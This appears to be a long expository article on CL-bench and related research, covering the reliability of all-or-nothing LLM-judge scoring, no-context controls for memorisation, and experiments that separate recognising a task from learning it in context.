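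In one failed answer that Dou and colleagues publish in full, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field. But it did not explain why it assumed a particular direction for the field, and it did not state the units of the position data. The instructions asked for a brief justification, so the missing explanation was a real omission. The missing units are a weaker reason to fail the answer, because the angle depends on the ratio between two components of the electron's velocity and is the same whatever unit of length is used.

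### Why the error types overlap

Dou and colleagues classified failures differently, by labeling whole answers instead of individual items. *CL-bench Life* defines the four labels:

- **Context ignored:** the answer leaves a necessary fact or constraint entirely unused.
- **Context misused:** the answer draws on the context but misinterprets it or fails to combine several pieces of it correctly.
- **Format error:** the answer breaks a rule about its format, whether or not its content is correct.
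- **Refusal:** the model declines the task or wrongly says that it lacks information.

An answer that misses five items can easily get several of these labels, for example by overlooking one rule, misapplying another and putting the result in the wrong kind of table. For GPT-5.1's failures on CL-bench, the four percentages add up to 153.5%, so the average failed answer had about 1.5 types of error.

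Because of this overlap, the labels only limit how many answers could have failed for a given reason. Format alone can explain at most 35.3% of GPT-5.1's failures on CL-bench and 13.2% of GPT-5.4's on CL-bench Life, and the true shares could be far smaller.

The two classifications often describe the same mistake, although Dou and colleagues blame ignored and misused context while Zhong and colleagues blame missed specifications. For example, if a log lacks its "Sequence_Gap_Warning" flag, Zhong and colleagues would count a missed specification, and Dou and colleagues could label the answer "context ignored".

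### Errors by the judge

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose GPT-5.1 wrongly fails 1% of the items that an answer meets. On a task with 16.6 items, a perfect answer would pass with probability 0.99^16.6, or about 85%, so about 15% of perfect answers would fail. On the task with 114 items, about 68% of perfect answers would fail.

Mistakes in the model's favor have much less effect, because an answer with, say, five unmet items passes only if the judge gets all five wrong. Random grading errors therefore lower the solve rate more than they raise it. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of items and made no other mistakes, GPT-5.1's 22.55% would correspond to a true solve rate of about 27%.

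The human check found over 90% of verdicts accurate, which puts a rough upper limit on this effect. Even if every inaccurate verdict had failed a perfect answer, correcting them would raise a model's score by at most about ten points. GPT-5.1 would rise from 23.7% to roughly 34%, still leaving most tasks unsolved.

The judge's instructions also encourage strict grading. Dou and colleagues tell it to look for "implicit requirements" in the rubric, such as language style and logical structure, and to insist that an answer satisfy everything in full. A judge that follows these instructions could fail an answer for missing a requirement that no expert wrote down. The judge also receives only the rubric and the answer, not the context. If a model finds a valid solution that the rubric's author didn't think of, the judge can't check it against the context.

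Some items are also hard to grade. In one CL-bench task, which Jin and colleagues reproduce, the model coordinates a flood response. The context forbids commands to pumps or gates while the power grid is overloaded, as it is in this scenario. But one of the 33 rubric items is whether the infrastructure command names both a piece of equipment and an action. A correct answer contains no such command, so the judge must decide whether to count the item as met.

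### What 90% agreement means

The two other models that repeated the grading agreed with GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time, but high agreement is partly expected because most answers fail. At the average solve rate of 17.2%, a judge that failed every answer without reading it would agree with GPT-5.1's verdicts on whole answers about 83% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

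κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges each pass 17.2% of answers at random, they will agree about 71.5% of the time (0.172² + 0.828²). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.715) / (1 − 0.715), or about 0.65.

Dou and colleagues give only the raw figure for CL-bench, but *CL-bench Life* reports both.

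| Pair of judges | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.2% | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.0% | 0.710 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 0.773 |

Researchers usually describe values in this range as substantial agreement, but judges with such values can still disagree about many individual tasks. The figures for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are consistent with each judge passing about 14% of the answers. In that case, each would have failed about a quarter of the answers that the other passed, so the two would give similar overall scores but noticeably different lists of solved tasks.

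A judge can also give different verdicts on the same item. When Jin and colleagues had a smaller model grade the same items several times, its verdicts matched only 88.3% of the time. If the errors were random, roughly 6% of its verdicts would be wrong. To address this, they graded each item separately and took the majority of three verdicts. GPT-5.1 is a stronger model and probably more consistent, but an error rate of 1% per item may be optimistic.

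Human graders would not necessarily do better. In *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two people scored parts of answers on a five-point scale. The kappa between them was 0.642, close to the average of 0.628 between a person and the model judge. The test covers everyday jobs such as planning a trip or comparing products, so these figures may not carry over to CL-bench, but they suggest that some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of grading open-ended work.

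### No human score

A solve rate of 23.7% would be much weaker relative to experts if they scored 95% than if they scored 40%. Dou and colleagues did not test people, so the human solve rate is unknown. They explain that the experts who wrote the material would be biased participants, while people from outside the field may lack the background to follow it. They suggest that a future study could give newcomers to a field the same material and a set time to learn it.

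Probably no one could get a perfect score. Suppose a careful professional meets 98% of the items, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of those. If the mistakes are independent, the professional would solve about 60% of the tasks. One who meets 95% of the items would solve about 36%. Real mistakes cluster, as GPT-5.1's did, so the actual figures would probably be higher. But a small difference in accuracy can greatly change the comparison. GPT-5.1 would be far behind the first professional and not very far behind the second, although both do their work well.

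### The case for strict scoring

In some kinds of work, one missed rule ruins the whole result. A drone delivery without an airspace request is illegal, even if the rest of the plan is good. An order to start pumps on an overloaded grid could make a flood worse. Someone who wants to use answers without checking them needs to know how often the whole answer is right, which an item pass rate of 76% doesn't measure.

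This argument is strongest when all items matter about equally, and they don't always. The flood rubric also includes an item on whether the answer uses a shared map and data package. An answer that misses only this item gets the same zero as one that gives a dangerous order.

Even models much newer than GPT-5.1 would look weak on *EverydayBench* if it accepted only perfect answers. Under its actual rule, an answer passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3 out of 5. The best models in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each passed 54.55% of the tasks under this rule. Among four of the highest-scoring systems, 57% of the parts fell short of a perfect 5, mostly by a single point. At that rate, if every part had to be perfect, a task with just three independent parts would have about an 8% chance of passing.

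Zhong and colleagues found little sign that the experts graded answers on private preferences no model could have known, which would be a more serious complaint. They could trace 95.5% of the specification items to the task or its context. In 71.6% of cases the requirement is explicit in the material, and in most of the others it follows from a procedure or structure shown there. Only 70 items, or 0.4%, had no basis in the material, and the remaining 4.1% were too brief to judge. Even if those 70 items all belonged to different tasks, they would affect fewer than 4% of the benchmark's tasks.

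The requirements are easy to overlook, though, because a model could infer only 23.3% of the specification items from the user's question. For the rest, it has to read the context for rules about how to do the job as well as for facts that answer the question. New employees do the same with a company handbook, so it seems reasonable to count this as part of learning from context.

Strict scoring also does little harm to comparisons between models. The rankings on *CL-bench Life* stayed broadly stable as the threshold rose from 60% to 100%, so a more lenient rule would raise scores without changing the order much. Smaller tests can be exceptions. *MMCL-Bench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six model configurations on 102 tasks that involve learning from images, manuals and videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for second by item pass rate but came fifth by solve rate, though it solved only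 five fewer tasks than the second-place model.

The best argument against simply switching to partial credit comes from the same test. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on a subset of 24 tasks, with and without the material that taught the rules.

| | Tasks solved | Items met |
|---|---|---|
| With the teaching material | 37.5% | 79.3% |
| Without the teaching material | 0% | 41.4% |

Without the material, the model solved none of the tasks but still met 41.4% of the items. It could therefore get more than half of the partial credit it received with the material without learning anything from it. Some items only require a sensible answer or a description of what is visible in the test image.

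An item pass rate is more informative when this floor is taken into account. The teaching material raised GPT-5.4's item pass rate by 37.9 points out of a possible 58.6, so it closed about 65% of the gap between knowing none of the new rules and a perfect score. That 65% is a better measure of how much the model learned than its 37.5% solve rate or its 79.3% item pass rate, though it comes from only 24 tasks, most of them synthetic. The same correction isn't yet possible for GPT-5.1's 76% on CL-bench, because Dou and colleagues reported how many tasks the model still solved without the contexts, but not how many items it still met.

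## Whether the tasks can be solved without the context

The simplest way to check whether a model is answering from memory is to delete the context, ask the same questions again and compare the scores. If the score does not drop, the test measures knowledge from pretraining. Both Tencent benchmarks include such a check.

For CL-bench, Dou and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 1,899 tasks at random, deleted the contexts and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1, which solved nine. For CL-bench Life, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the user's final question from each task, and it solved about seven of 405.

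| Test | Model | Solved with context | Solved without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-bench | GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 0.9% |
| CL-bench Life | GPT-5.4 | 19.3% | 1.7% |
| – conversations and social interactions | GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| – fragmented notes and revisions | GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| – behavioural records | GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 2.2% |

Nearly all the successes therefore depended on the context. Tasks that GPT-5.1 could solve from memory alone would account for only about 4% of its normal score. It is also very unlikely that many of the tasks had leaked into its training data with their answers.

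But a task can depend on its context without requiring any learning from it. Looking up a stranger's phone number, for example, requires a phone book but no learning. A model would also score close to zero on a test made up entirely of such lookups if the context were removed.

Deleting the whole context also removes information other than the new knowledge. In the CL-bench task about electrons, the model already knows the physics, but it cannot do the calculation without the measurements. In CL-bench Life, 59.8% of the tasks include earlier turns of a conversation, and the researchers deleted those too. However much the model knows, it then cannot tell what a final question such as "Which of those should I cut first?" refers to.

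Removing only the teaching material would be more informative, much as Chen and colleagues did with their tasks. In a legal task, researchers could delete the invented legal code and keep the facts of the dispute.

### Why strict scoring pushes the result towards zero

A model with complete knowledge of the subject could still score close to zero without the context, because it would have to guess the required form of the answer. For example, it might identify a skipped event number as suspicious, but it would have no way to predict that the log must flag the gap as "Sequence_Gap_Warning".

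Zhong and colleagues' item counts give a rough idea of the size of this effect. They imply that an average CL-bench task has about seven specification items that a model could not infer from the question and would have to guess. If the model had an even chance of guessing each one and got everything else right, it would solve one task in 128, or 0.8%.

The closeness to GPT-5.1's 0.9% is a coincidence, since rubrics vary in length and most of these requirements are harder to guess than a coin toss. Still, one would expect a score of around 1% whether or not the model already knew the subject.

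The share of rubric items that a model meets without the context would be more informative than the solve rate, particularly if content and specification items were counted separately. With the context, GPT-5.1 met 73.4% of the content items. A solve rate of 0.9% without the context is compatible with its meeting either 60% or 10% of them without it. At 60%, most of what looked like learning would be recall, while 10% would mean the material was new to the model.

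Dou and colleagues do not report this figure, and *CL-bench Life* gives results under more lenient pass marks only for answers written with the context. The figure could be far higher than the solve rate, as it was in Chen and colleagues' small experiment.

### Puzzles in unfamiliar languages

Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, offer a test with finer scoring. A typical puzzle lists phrases in a language the students don't know, with English translations. The students work out the vocabulary and grammar from these, then translate new phrases. The puzzle contains everything they need, and each translation counts separately, so partial knowledge affects the score.

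Researchers have used the no-context check on these puzzles for some time. *LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) scored models on accuracy and on how much they improved over a no-context baseline, to penalise memorisation. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) tested three newer models on 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the official one exactly. The last column of the table shows each model's gain as a share of the largest gain it could have made.

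| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.3% | 43.3% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.1% | 39.7% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.0% | 74.7% | 65% |

The figures with examples leave out the few puzzles that a model declined to answer. Human contestants averaged about 48% on the same puzzles.

Without the examples, each model still got more than a third of its original score. GPT-5.4 solved 1.7% of the tasks in CL-bench Life without context, but it got ten times that share of the translations right without the examples. The difference is due partly to the scoring and partly to the material. The organisers publish old puzzles online, and the set includes languages such as Swedish, Welsh and Turkish, which are in any leading model's pretraining data. Models should have much less to recall for CL-bench's invented material,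 though the published solve rate can't show how much less.

### When the context works as a reminder

A no-context score can also understate what a model has memorised, because the context may help the model recall it. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with GPT-4 in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*. They took items from four public datasets that were probably in its training data, split each item in two, and asked the model to supply the second half from the first. They counted a completion as memorised if it matched the original exactly or almost exactly.

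With no other items in the prompt, GPT-4 reproduced between 11% and 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. When the prompt also contained 100 or 200 other items from the same dataset, it reproduced between 24% and 75%. The added items did not contain the missing text, but they seem to have helped GPT-4 recall it.

Golchin and colleagues also measured GPT-4's accuracy on the datasets' intended tasks, such as classifying questions by topic. Accuracy and memorisation rose together on three of the four datasets, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00, but the correlation on the fourth was −0.30. Each correlation rests on only five points, one for each number of examples, and anything else that improves with more examples would produce the same pattern. The experiment shows that examples can lead GPT-4 to reproduce memorised text, but not that this text caused the better answers.

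This 2024 result covers one model and some well-known datasets. For CL-bench, it matters mainly for the real but obscure documents, since a model can't recall an invented legal code from its training data. If a real manual was in that data, seeing part of it could prompt the model to recall the rest, and the no-context test would not detect this.

Majmudar and Filatova looked for a similar effect in newer models by deleting one example from each puzzle. To choose it, they counted how many questions needed a word that appeared only in that example. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example was indispensable by this measure.

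One of the puzzles is about Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist scripture. Only one of its six examples contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the eight questions need it. Without that example, a solver should get at most six right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88%, or seven out of eight, both with the example and without it.

Gemini may have answered correctly because it already knew some Pali, or it may have worked out the missing word from the questions. One of the two questions is a Pali sentence containing *hoti*, and a solver can translate all the other words in it. A careful reader could infer that *hoti* means "is" and use it in the other question. So the puzzle was still solvable after the deletion, and Gemini may have learned a little from context.

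The overall results are similarly ambiguous. On 21 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well on a version it had labelled unsolvable, and on seven of these it did better. However, on one of the 21 it got nothing right on either version. Gemini also attempted each version only once, and its scores seem to vary a good deal between attempts. On one puzzle, deleting an unnecessary example lowered its score from 100% to 60%. Majmudar and Filatova do not claim to separate memorisation from inference, and their results are only weak evidence that Gemini was recalling answers.

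### Making memory give the wrong answer

Another control, which CL-bench uses for some of its material, is to change a familiar fact or rule so that a model relying on memory will get the answer wrong. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested earlier models, including GPT-4, with this method. They took 11 kinds of task that models did well and changed one underlying assumption in each. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start.

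A model could fail such a task because it overlooked the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much easier question, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model had understood the rule. On most of the changed tasks, the models did better than chance but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual assumptions.

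These models are long out of date, but the design still has an advantage over CL-bench because every altered task has a familiar counterpart. Dou and colleagues report no scores for unaltered versions of their tasks. When a model fails a task with a changed definition, its old knowledge may have interfered, or the task may have been too hard under any definition. If the model easily solved the same task with the real definition, interference would be the more likely cause.

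### Disguising the language

A test can also remove the help of memory without changing the reasoning a task requires. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang et al., 2026) did this for 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad by replacing the letters of each language with other letters. Knowing Turkish vocabulary then helps a model little, because the words are spelled differently.

Random replacement would have ruined many of the puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" has four forms, *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* and *-sız*, and the last vowel of the word determines which is used. A solver can discover this rule only if the replacement preserves the vowel groupings. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate replacement rules for each problem by hand, and two medallists from the international olympiad confirmed that the same steps still solved a sample of the disguised problems.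 With up to six disguised versions of each problem, the test has 6,995 questions.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, and none scored above 48% on the disguised ones. The losses were largest for widely spoken languages, averaging 59 percentage points for Japanese and Finnish. Remembered answers don't seem to be the main cause, because scores fell by a similar amount on five problems that the olympiad had not yet published online. More likely, the models had been using their general knowledge of the languages.

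Some of the drop may have nothing to do with knowledge, since strange spelling could make a puzzle harder for anyone. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues randomly gave 172 people either an original or a disguised version of one of six easier problems. People did 5.7 points worse on the disguised versions. Models did 8.6 points worse on the same six problems, but those trained to reason at length did only 5.8 points worse, about the same as the people. The disguise may have removed little knowledge that these stronger models were relying on, at least on easier problems.

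Khouja and colleagues also removed the essential information from both versions and tested two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right. In some cases it simply translated the sentence, as when it gave the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". It got 2% of the disguised questions right, mostly ones with answers that are easy to guess.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, disguised |
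|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 13.9% | 16% | 8% |
| Single character | 14.0% | 3% | 3% |
| Yes or no | 0.6% | 62% | 31% |
| Other | 71.6% | 7% | 1% |

This is better evidence that a test contains new material than the 0.9% on CL-bench, because each question counts separately, so partial knowledge would have raised the score. It also means that very little of GPT-5's 48% on the disguised questions with context can have come from memory or guessing. A strong model might sometimes recognise the disguised language, but it would also have to work that out from the examples.

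GPT-5's success was also fairly consistent. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each question set on which a model did worst, GPT-5 still scored 29%. They also read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning for two problems with questions it answered correctly in every version. In one passage, the model identified verb prefixes that changed with the subject and worked out that "si-" meant "they". They found many more cases in which the reasoning failed, often by repeating the same analysis and reaching different conclusions. But where it succeeded, the model could not have looked up the rule in the puzzle, which gives only example phrases and their translations.

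## Experiments that separate recognising a task from learning it

A model that fails without the context and succeeds with it may have learned a new rule from the context, or it may only have identified which of its existing skills the user wanted. Researchers have studied this difference mainly through in-context learning, where the context is a set of worked examples, because they can corrupt the examples in precise ways and see how the answers change.

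### Wrong labels that still helped

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of a text, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. The examples had correct labels in one condition and randomly drawn labels in another, where a positive review might be labelled "negative".

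Examples with correct labels generally helped a good deal compared with no examples, but examples with random labels helped almost as much. Switching from correct to random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. When two models were tested with every label wrong, they kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples in three of the four comparisons.

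To find out what the examples contributed, Min and colleagues changed other parts of them. Replacing the texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. For models that predicted the label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points. When the prompt listed only texts or only labels, models scored about as badly as they did with no examples, or worse. The examples had mostly shown the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to set them out.

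Min and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn new tasks from the examples if learning means capturing the link between inputs and labels, but that they did if learning includes adapting to a required format and set of answers. Dou and colleagues' definition of context learning is closer to this broader definition, since it treats instructions about the form of an answer as knowledge to learn.

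Some results differ sharply from the averages. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a fairly mild form of corruption, because in a task with two labels about half of them will be right by chance, and the wrong ones don't follow a consistent alternative rule. Min and colleagues cite later work by Kim and others in which consistently reversing the labels substantially lowered classification scores.

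### Symbols in place of labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two processes names. Task recognition means using the examples to identify a task the model could already do. Task learning means picking up from them a link between inputs and labels that the model did not have before. With correct labels both can contribute, so an ordinary test can't tell them apart. Pan and colleagues therefore compared three versions of the same prompt, which would look roughly like this for a sentiment task:

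| Review | Correct labels | Random labels | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish" | positive | negative | 1 |
| "Two hours I will never get back" | negative | negative | 0 |
| "I laughed until I cried" | positive | positive | 1 |
| "The plot makes no sense" | negative | positive | 0 |
| **New review:** "The cast is superb" | **positive** | **positive** | **1** |

The last row shows the answer that counts as correct. A model that could only recognise tasks would identify this one from the film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", and would answer correctly in the first two versions. In the third it would have to guess, because nothing in pretraining links praise with the number 1. A model that relied only on the pairs would answer correctly in the first and third versions but would have to guess in the second, where the pairs contain no pattern.

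Pan and colleagues state the condition for pure recognition as an equation. If x is the new review and y its label, then:

P(y | x, the example pairs) = P(y | x, the example reviews, the example labels)

The right-hand side contains the reviews and the labels but not which label belongs to which review. A model that satisfies the equation would give the same answer if someone shuffled the labels.

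In the symbol version, the researchers removed all wording that described the task. They also reassigned the symbols at random for every question, because they found that models already associated "0" with negative sentiment.

They ran the three versions on 16 classification datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points when given eight examples, and neither larger models nor more examples raised accuracy much further. With symbols, small models gained little from extra examples, but large ones improved steadily. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with symbols as with correct labels.

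This helps explain Min and colleagues' result, because most of their models had 13 billion weights or fewer. Pan and colleagues found that the performance gap between correct and random labels was small for small models and widened as the models grew.

However, the sentiment task requires very little learning. Once a model has noticed that the reviews divide into praise and complaint, it only has to learn whether 1 means praise or complaint, which is a single bit of information. Everything else, including how to tell praise from complaint, comes from pretraining. Scores with symbols also rose more slowly on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning may partly be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model matches the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has.

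All of these models are several generations old. The much newer GPT-5 answered nearly half of the questions in Khouja and colleagues' disguised olympiad puzzles, which apply a similar idea but require a solver to learn many word meanings and some grammar. If task learning in 2023 meant learning one bit of information, models could learn considerably more by the time of GPT-5.

### Why recognition should come easily

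*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) offers a mathematical reason why examples might mainly identify a task. The paper treats pretraining text as a mixture of many unlabelled tasks, such as translating, summarising or judging sentiment. A model that learns to predict this text well must in effect learn each task. The examples a user later supplies are evidence about which of these tasks applies.

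The calculation is ordinary Bayesian updating. For any two candidate tasks A and B:

odds of A against B after k examples = prior odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Each r is the probability of one example under task A divided by its probability under task B. Suppose sentiment labelling is a thousand times rarer in pretraining than topic labelling, but each example in the prompt is twice as probable under sentiment labelling. After 10 examples, the odds are about even, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. After 20, they are about a thousand to one in favour of sentiment labelling. Because the ratios multiply, the probability of the wrong tasks falls exponentially as examples are added, and Wies and colleagues prove that a manageable number of examples is enough. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) had already developed the same idea, but according to Wies and colleagues,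 its guarantee required an unlimited number of examples and a narrower model of pretraining text.

The proof still works when the labels are randomly flipped. A wrong label counts only a limited amount against the correct task, because the theory assumes that every token has some minimum probability under every task. The text of the review still counts in favour of the correct task. If the tasks differ enough, the text outweighs the wrong labels, which matches what Min and colleagues observed.

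The theory's restrictive assumption is that the user's task is already in the mixture of tasks. The theory therefore explains how a model could find a task it knows, and Wies and colleagues leave its extension to new tasks as an open question. Several of the other assumptions seem harmless: pretraining must have captured the mixture well, no task in it can be vanishingly rare, and consecutive examples must be nearly independent.

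The theory only partly covers CL-bench's invented material. A model can recognise the general task of applying statutes to a dispute, but it has to get the articles of an invented legal code from the context.

Other theorists have proposed that a model reading examples does something close to training, in effect adjusting a small internal model. That would be learning in a fuller sense than recognising a task. Wies and colleagues object that such work shows only that the architecture of language models can do this, and doesn't explain why pretraining on ordinary text would lead them to do it.

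### What more examples add

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, looked more closely at where the benefit of examples comes from. They tested four chat models of the time, including GPT-3.5, on nine classification datasets, with five examples per prompt. They then divided the improvement into three parts:

- **Allowed answers:** the model stops giving answers outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" when the choices are positive and negative.
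- **Wording:** the model stops phrasing a permitted answer in a way the grading program can't read.
- **Judgement:** the model changes a valid but wrong answer to the right one.

The first two parts accounted for a large share of the gain. The third was unreliable. It was negative for at least one model on every dataset, meaning the examples spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. An instruction listing the permitted answers worked about as well as the examples. But judgement improved markedly when Long and colleagues chose the examples most similar to each question.

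Similar examples also seem to explain much of the gain from putting hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 points over five datasets. In one of these, Banking-77, the model must sort customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, such as "lost or stolen card". With a single example, choosing one similar to the message being sorted, instead of a random one, raised accuracy on this dataset by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage shrank to 4.9 points, presumably because a large random set already contains some similar messages.

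*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports a compatible result from 18 datasets. When a prompt could hold very many examples, collecting enough of them mattered more than selecting the best ones.

Bertsch and colleagues then tested whether the model was combining the examples into a general rule as it read them. Normally, a model can interpret each example using all the earlier ones. The researchers restricted this to examples in the same block, two neighbouring blocks and the first block in the prompt. The model could still use every example when answering the final question. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to preserve 95% of the normal performance. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes mostly from consulting relevant examples when the question arrives, rather than from working out a better boundary between the categories.

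The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Since the model could use every example when processing the question, it could still have combined many of them at that point. Consulting similar cases can also be a form of learning. Nearest-neighbour classification, a standard statistical method, gives a new case the label of the known cases closest to it, and it works even when the labels are meaningless symbols. But it doesn't produce a general rule, and it helps little when no example resembles the question.

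Bertsch and colleagues worked mostly with models of about 7 billion weights, but also ran two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on a dataset with 151 categories. Both levelled off fairly early, and part of their improvement came from no longer outputting categories that weren't in the dataset.

### Tasks that similar examples can't solve

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, devised a way to tell which tasks depend on similar examples. They removed the tenth of the examples most similar to the question and recorded the score, then restored them and removed the least similar tenth instead. The sample learning ratio compares the two:

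ratio = score without the least similar tenth / score without the most similar tenth

The ratio is a model's score without the least similar tenth of the examples divided by its score without the most similar tenth, averaged over seven prompt lengths. If a model scores 80 without the least similar examples and 64 without the most similar ones, the ratio is 1.25, so its score depended heavily on the similar examples. A ratio near 1 means that it made little difference which tenth was missing.

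Classification tasks had high ratios. Mathematics, summarisation and most of the symbolic puzzles had ratios near 1. Zou and colleagues infer that this second group of tasks requires a model to learn from all the examples together. Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, scores the two groups separately. The table shows two of the twelve models they tested.

| Model and type of task | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
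|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B, similar examples suffice | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2-72B, all examples matter | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, similar examples suffice | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, all examples matter | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |

Both models doubled their scores on the first group as the prompt grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, but their scores on the second barely changed. This difference may mean that models can consult examples but can't generalise from them. A ratio near 1 can also mean that the examples hardly matter. A model that already knows how to solve equations gains little from a hundred more solved examples, so removing any of them makes little difference. Zou and colleagues checked this by filling the prompt with repeated examples instead of new ones, and on some of these tasks new examples were not significantly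 better. The flat scores may therefore show that there was little left to learn. Llama's collapse at 128,000 tokens is a separate problem, which Zou and colleagues suspect comes from too little training on long inputs.

### Rules that a model could not have memorised

Tasks with made-up symbols contain much less for a model to recognise. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) used nine such tasks to test GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. Most required a yes-or-no decision about a string of symbols, such as whether it contained an even number of zeros. Each prompt included up to 100 examples. De Wynter varied the instructions, the order of the examples and how much the test strings differed from the examples, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. De Wynter also deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned the rule would score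 about 95%.

| Task | Best average accuracy over the models |
|---|---|
| Does the string contain a given pattern? | 94% |
| Does it contain an even number of zeros? | 80% |
| Do these moves lead through the maze? | 63% |
| Is the second half the first half reversed? | 61% |
| What balance is left in the vending machine? | 16% |

Guessing would score 50% on every task except the last. The models therefore solved the first task, made real progress on the second and did only somewhat better than chance on the next two.

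Some of the findings favour learning. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and typically peaked at 50 to 100, far more than the handful users tend to supply. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models started badly, but with enough examples they came close to their normal accuracy. They must have inferred the task from the examples, because the instructions no longer described it.

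However, accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, and it fell fastest when the prompt included instructions to reason in steps. Scores also varied widely between closely related tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning, but not a robust one.

That verdict depends on a strict definition of learning. De Wynter counts a task as learned only if the model's error stays below a set limit with high probability, even on new cases drawn from a different distribution than the examples. Wies and colleagues also use the probably approximately correct learning framework, but they draw the test questions from the same distribution as the examples. A student who masters three-digit subtraction but stumbles on eight digits would pass under Wies and colleagues' definition and might fail under de Wynter's.

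The low scores also combine failures to learn a rule with failures to apply it. No model exceeded 20% on the vending-machine sum with any type of prompt, even one that supplied a formal description of the rules. A model that gets the balance wrong when given the rules probably can't do the calculation in one step. De Wynter left out reasoning models and conjectures that they would do better but would still struggle with complex tasks and unfamiliar test cases. All ten models in the CL-bench launch ran in reasoning modes, so de Wynter's accuracy figures are a poor guide to what those models can do.

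In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built tasks from random tokens. In the simplest, a prompt contains a random sequence followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the same sequence again, and the model has to supply the target. Models with more than 400 million weights were almost always right. The researchers had just generated the sequences, so the models can't have memorised them in training. In-context learning therefore can't consist entirely of recalling training data, although some readers might conclude otherwise from Golchin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4.

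Copying a target from earlier in the prompt is only retrieval, though. Another of their tasks comes closer to learning a rule. The model sees several lists of four random words, each followed by the word from the same position, and then has to give the word from that position in a new list. Picking one of the four words at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Position of the word to copy | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
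|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

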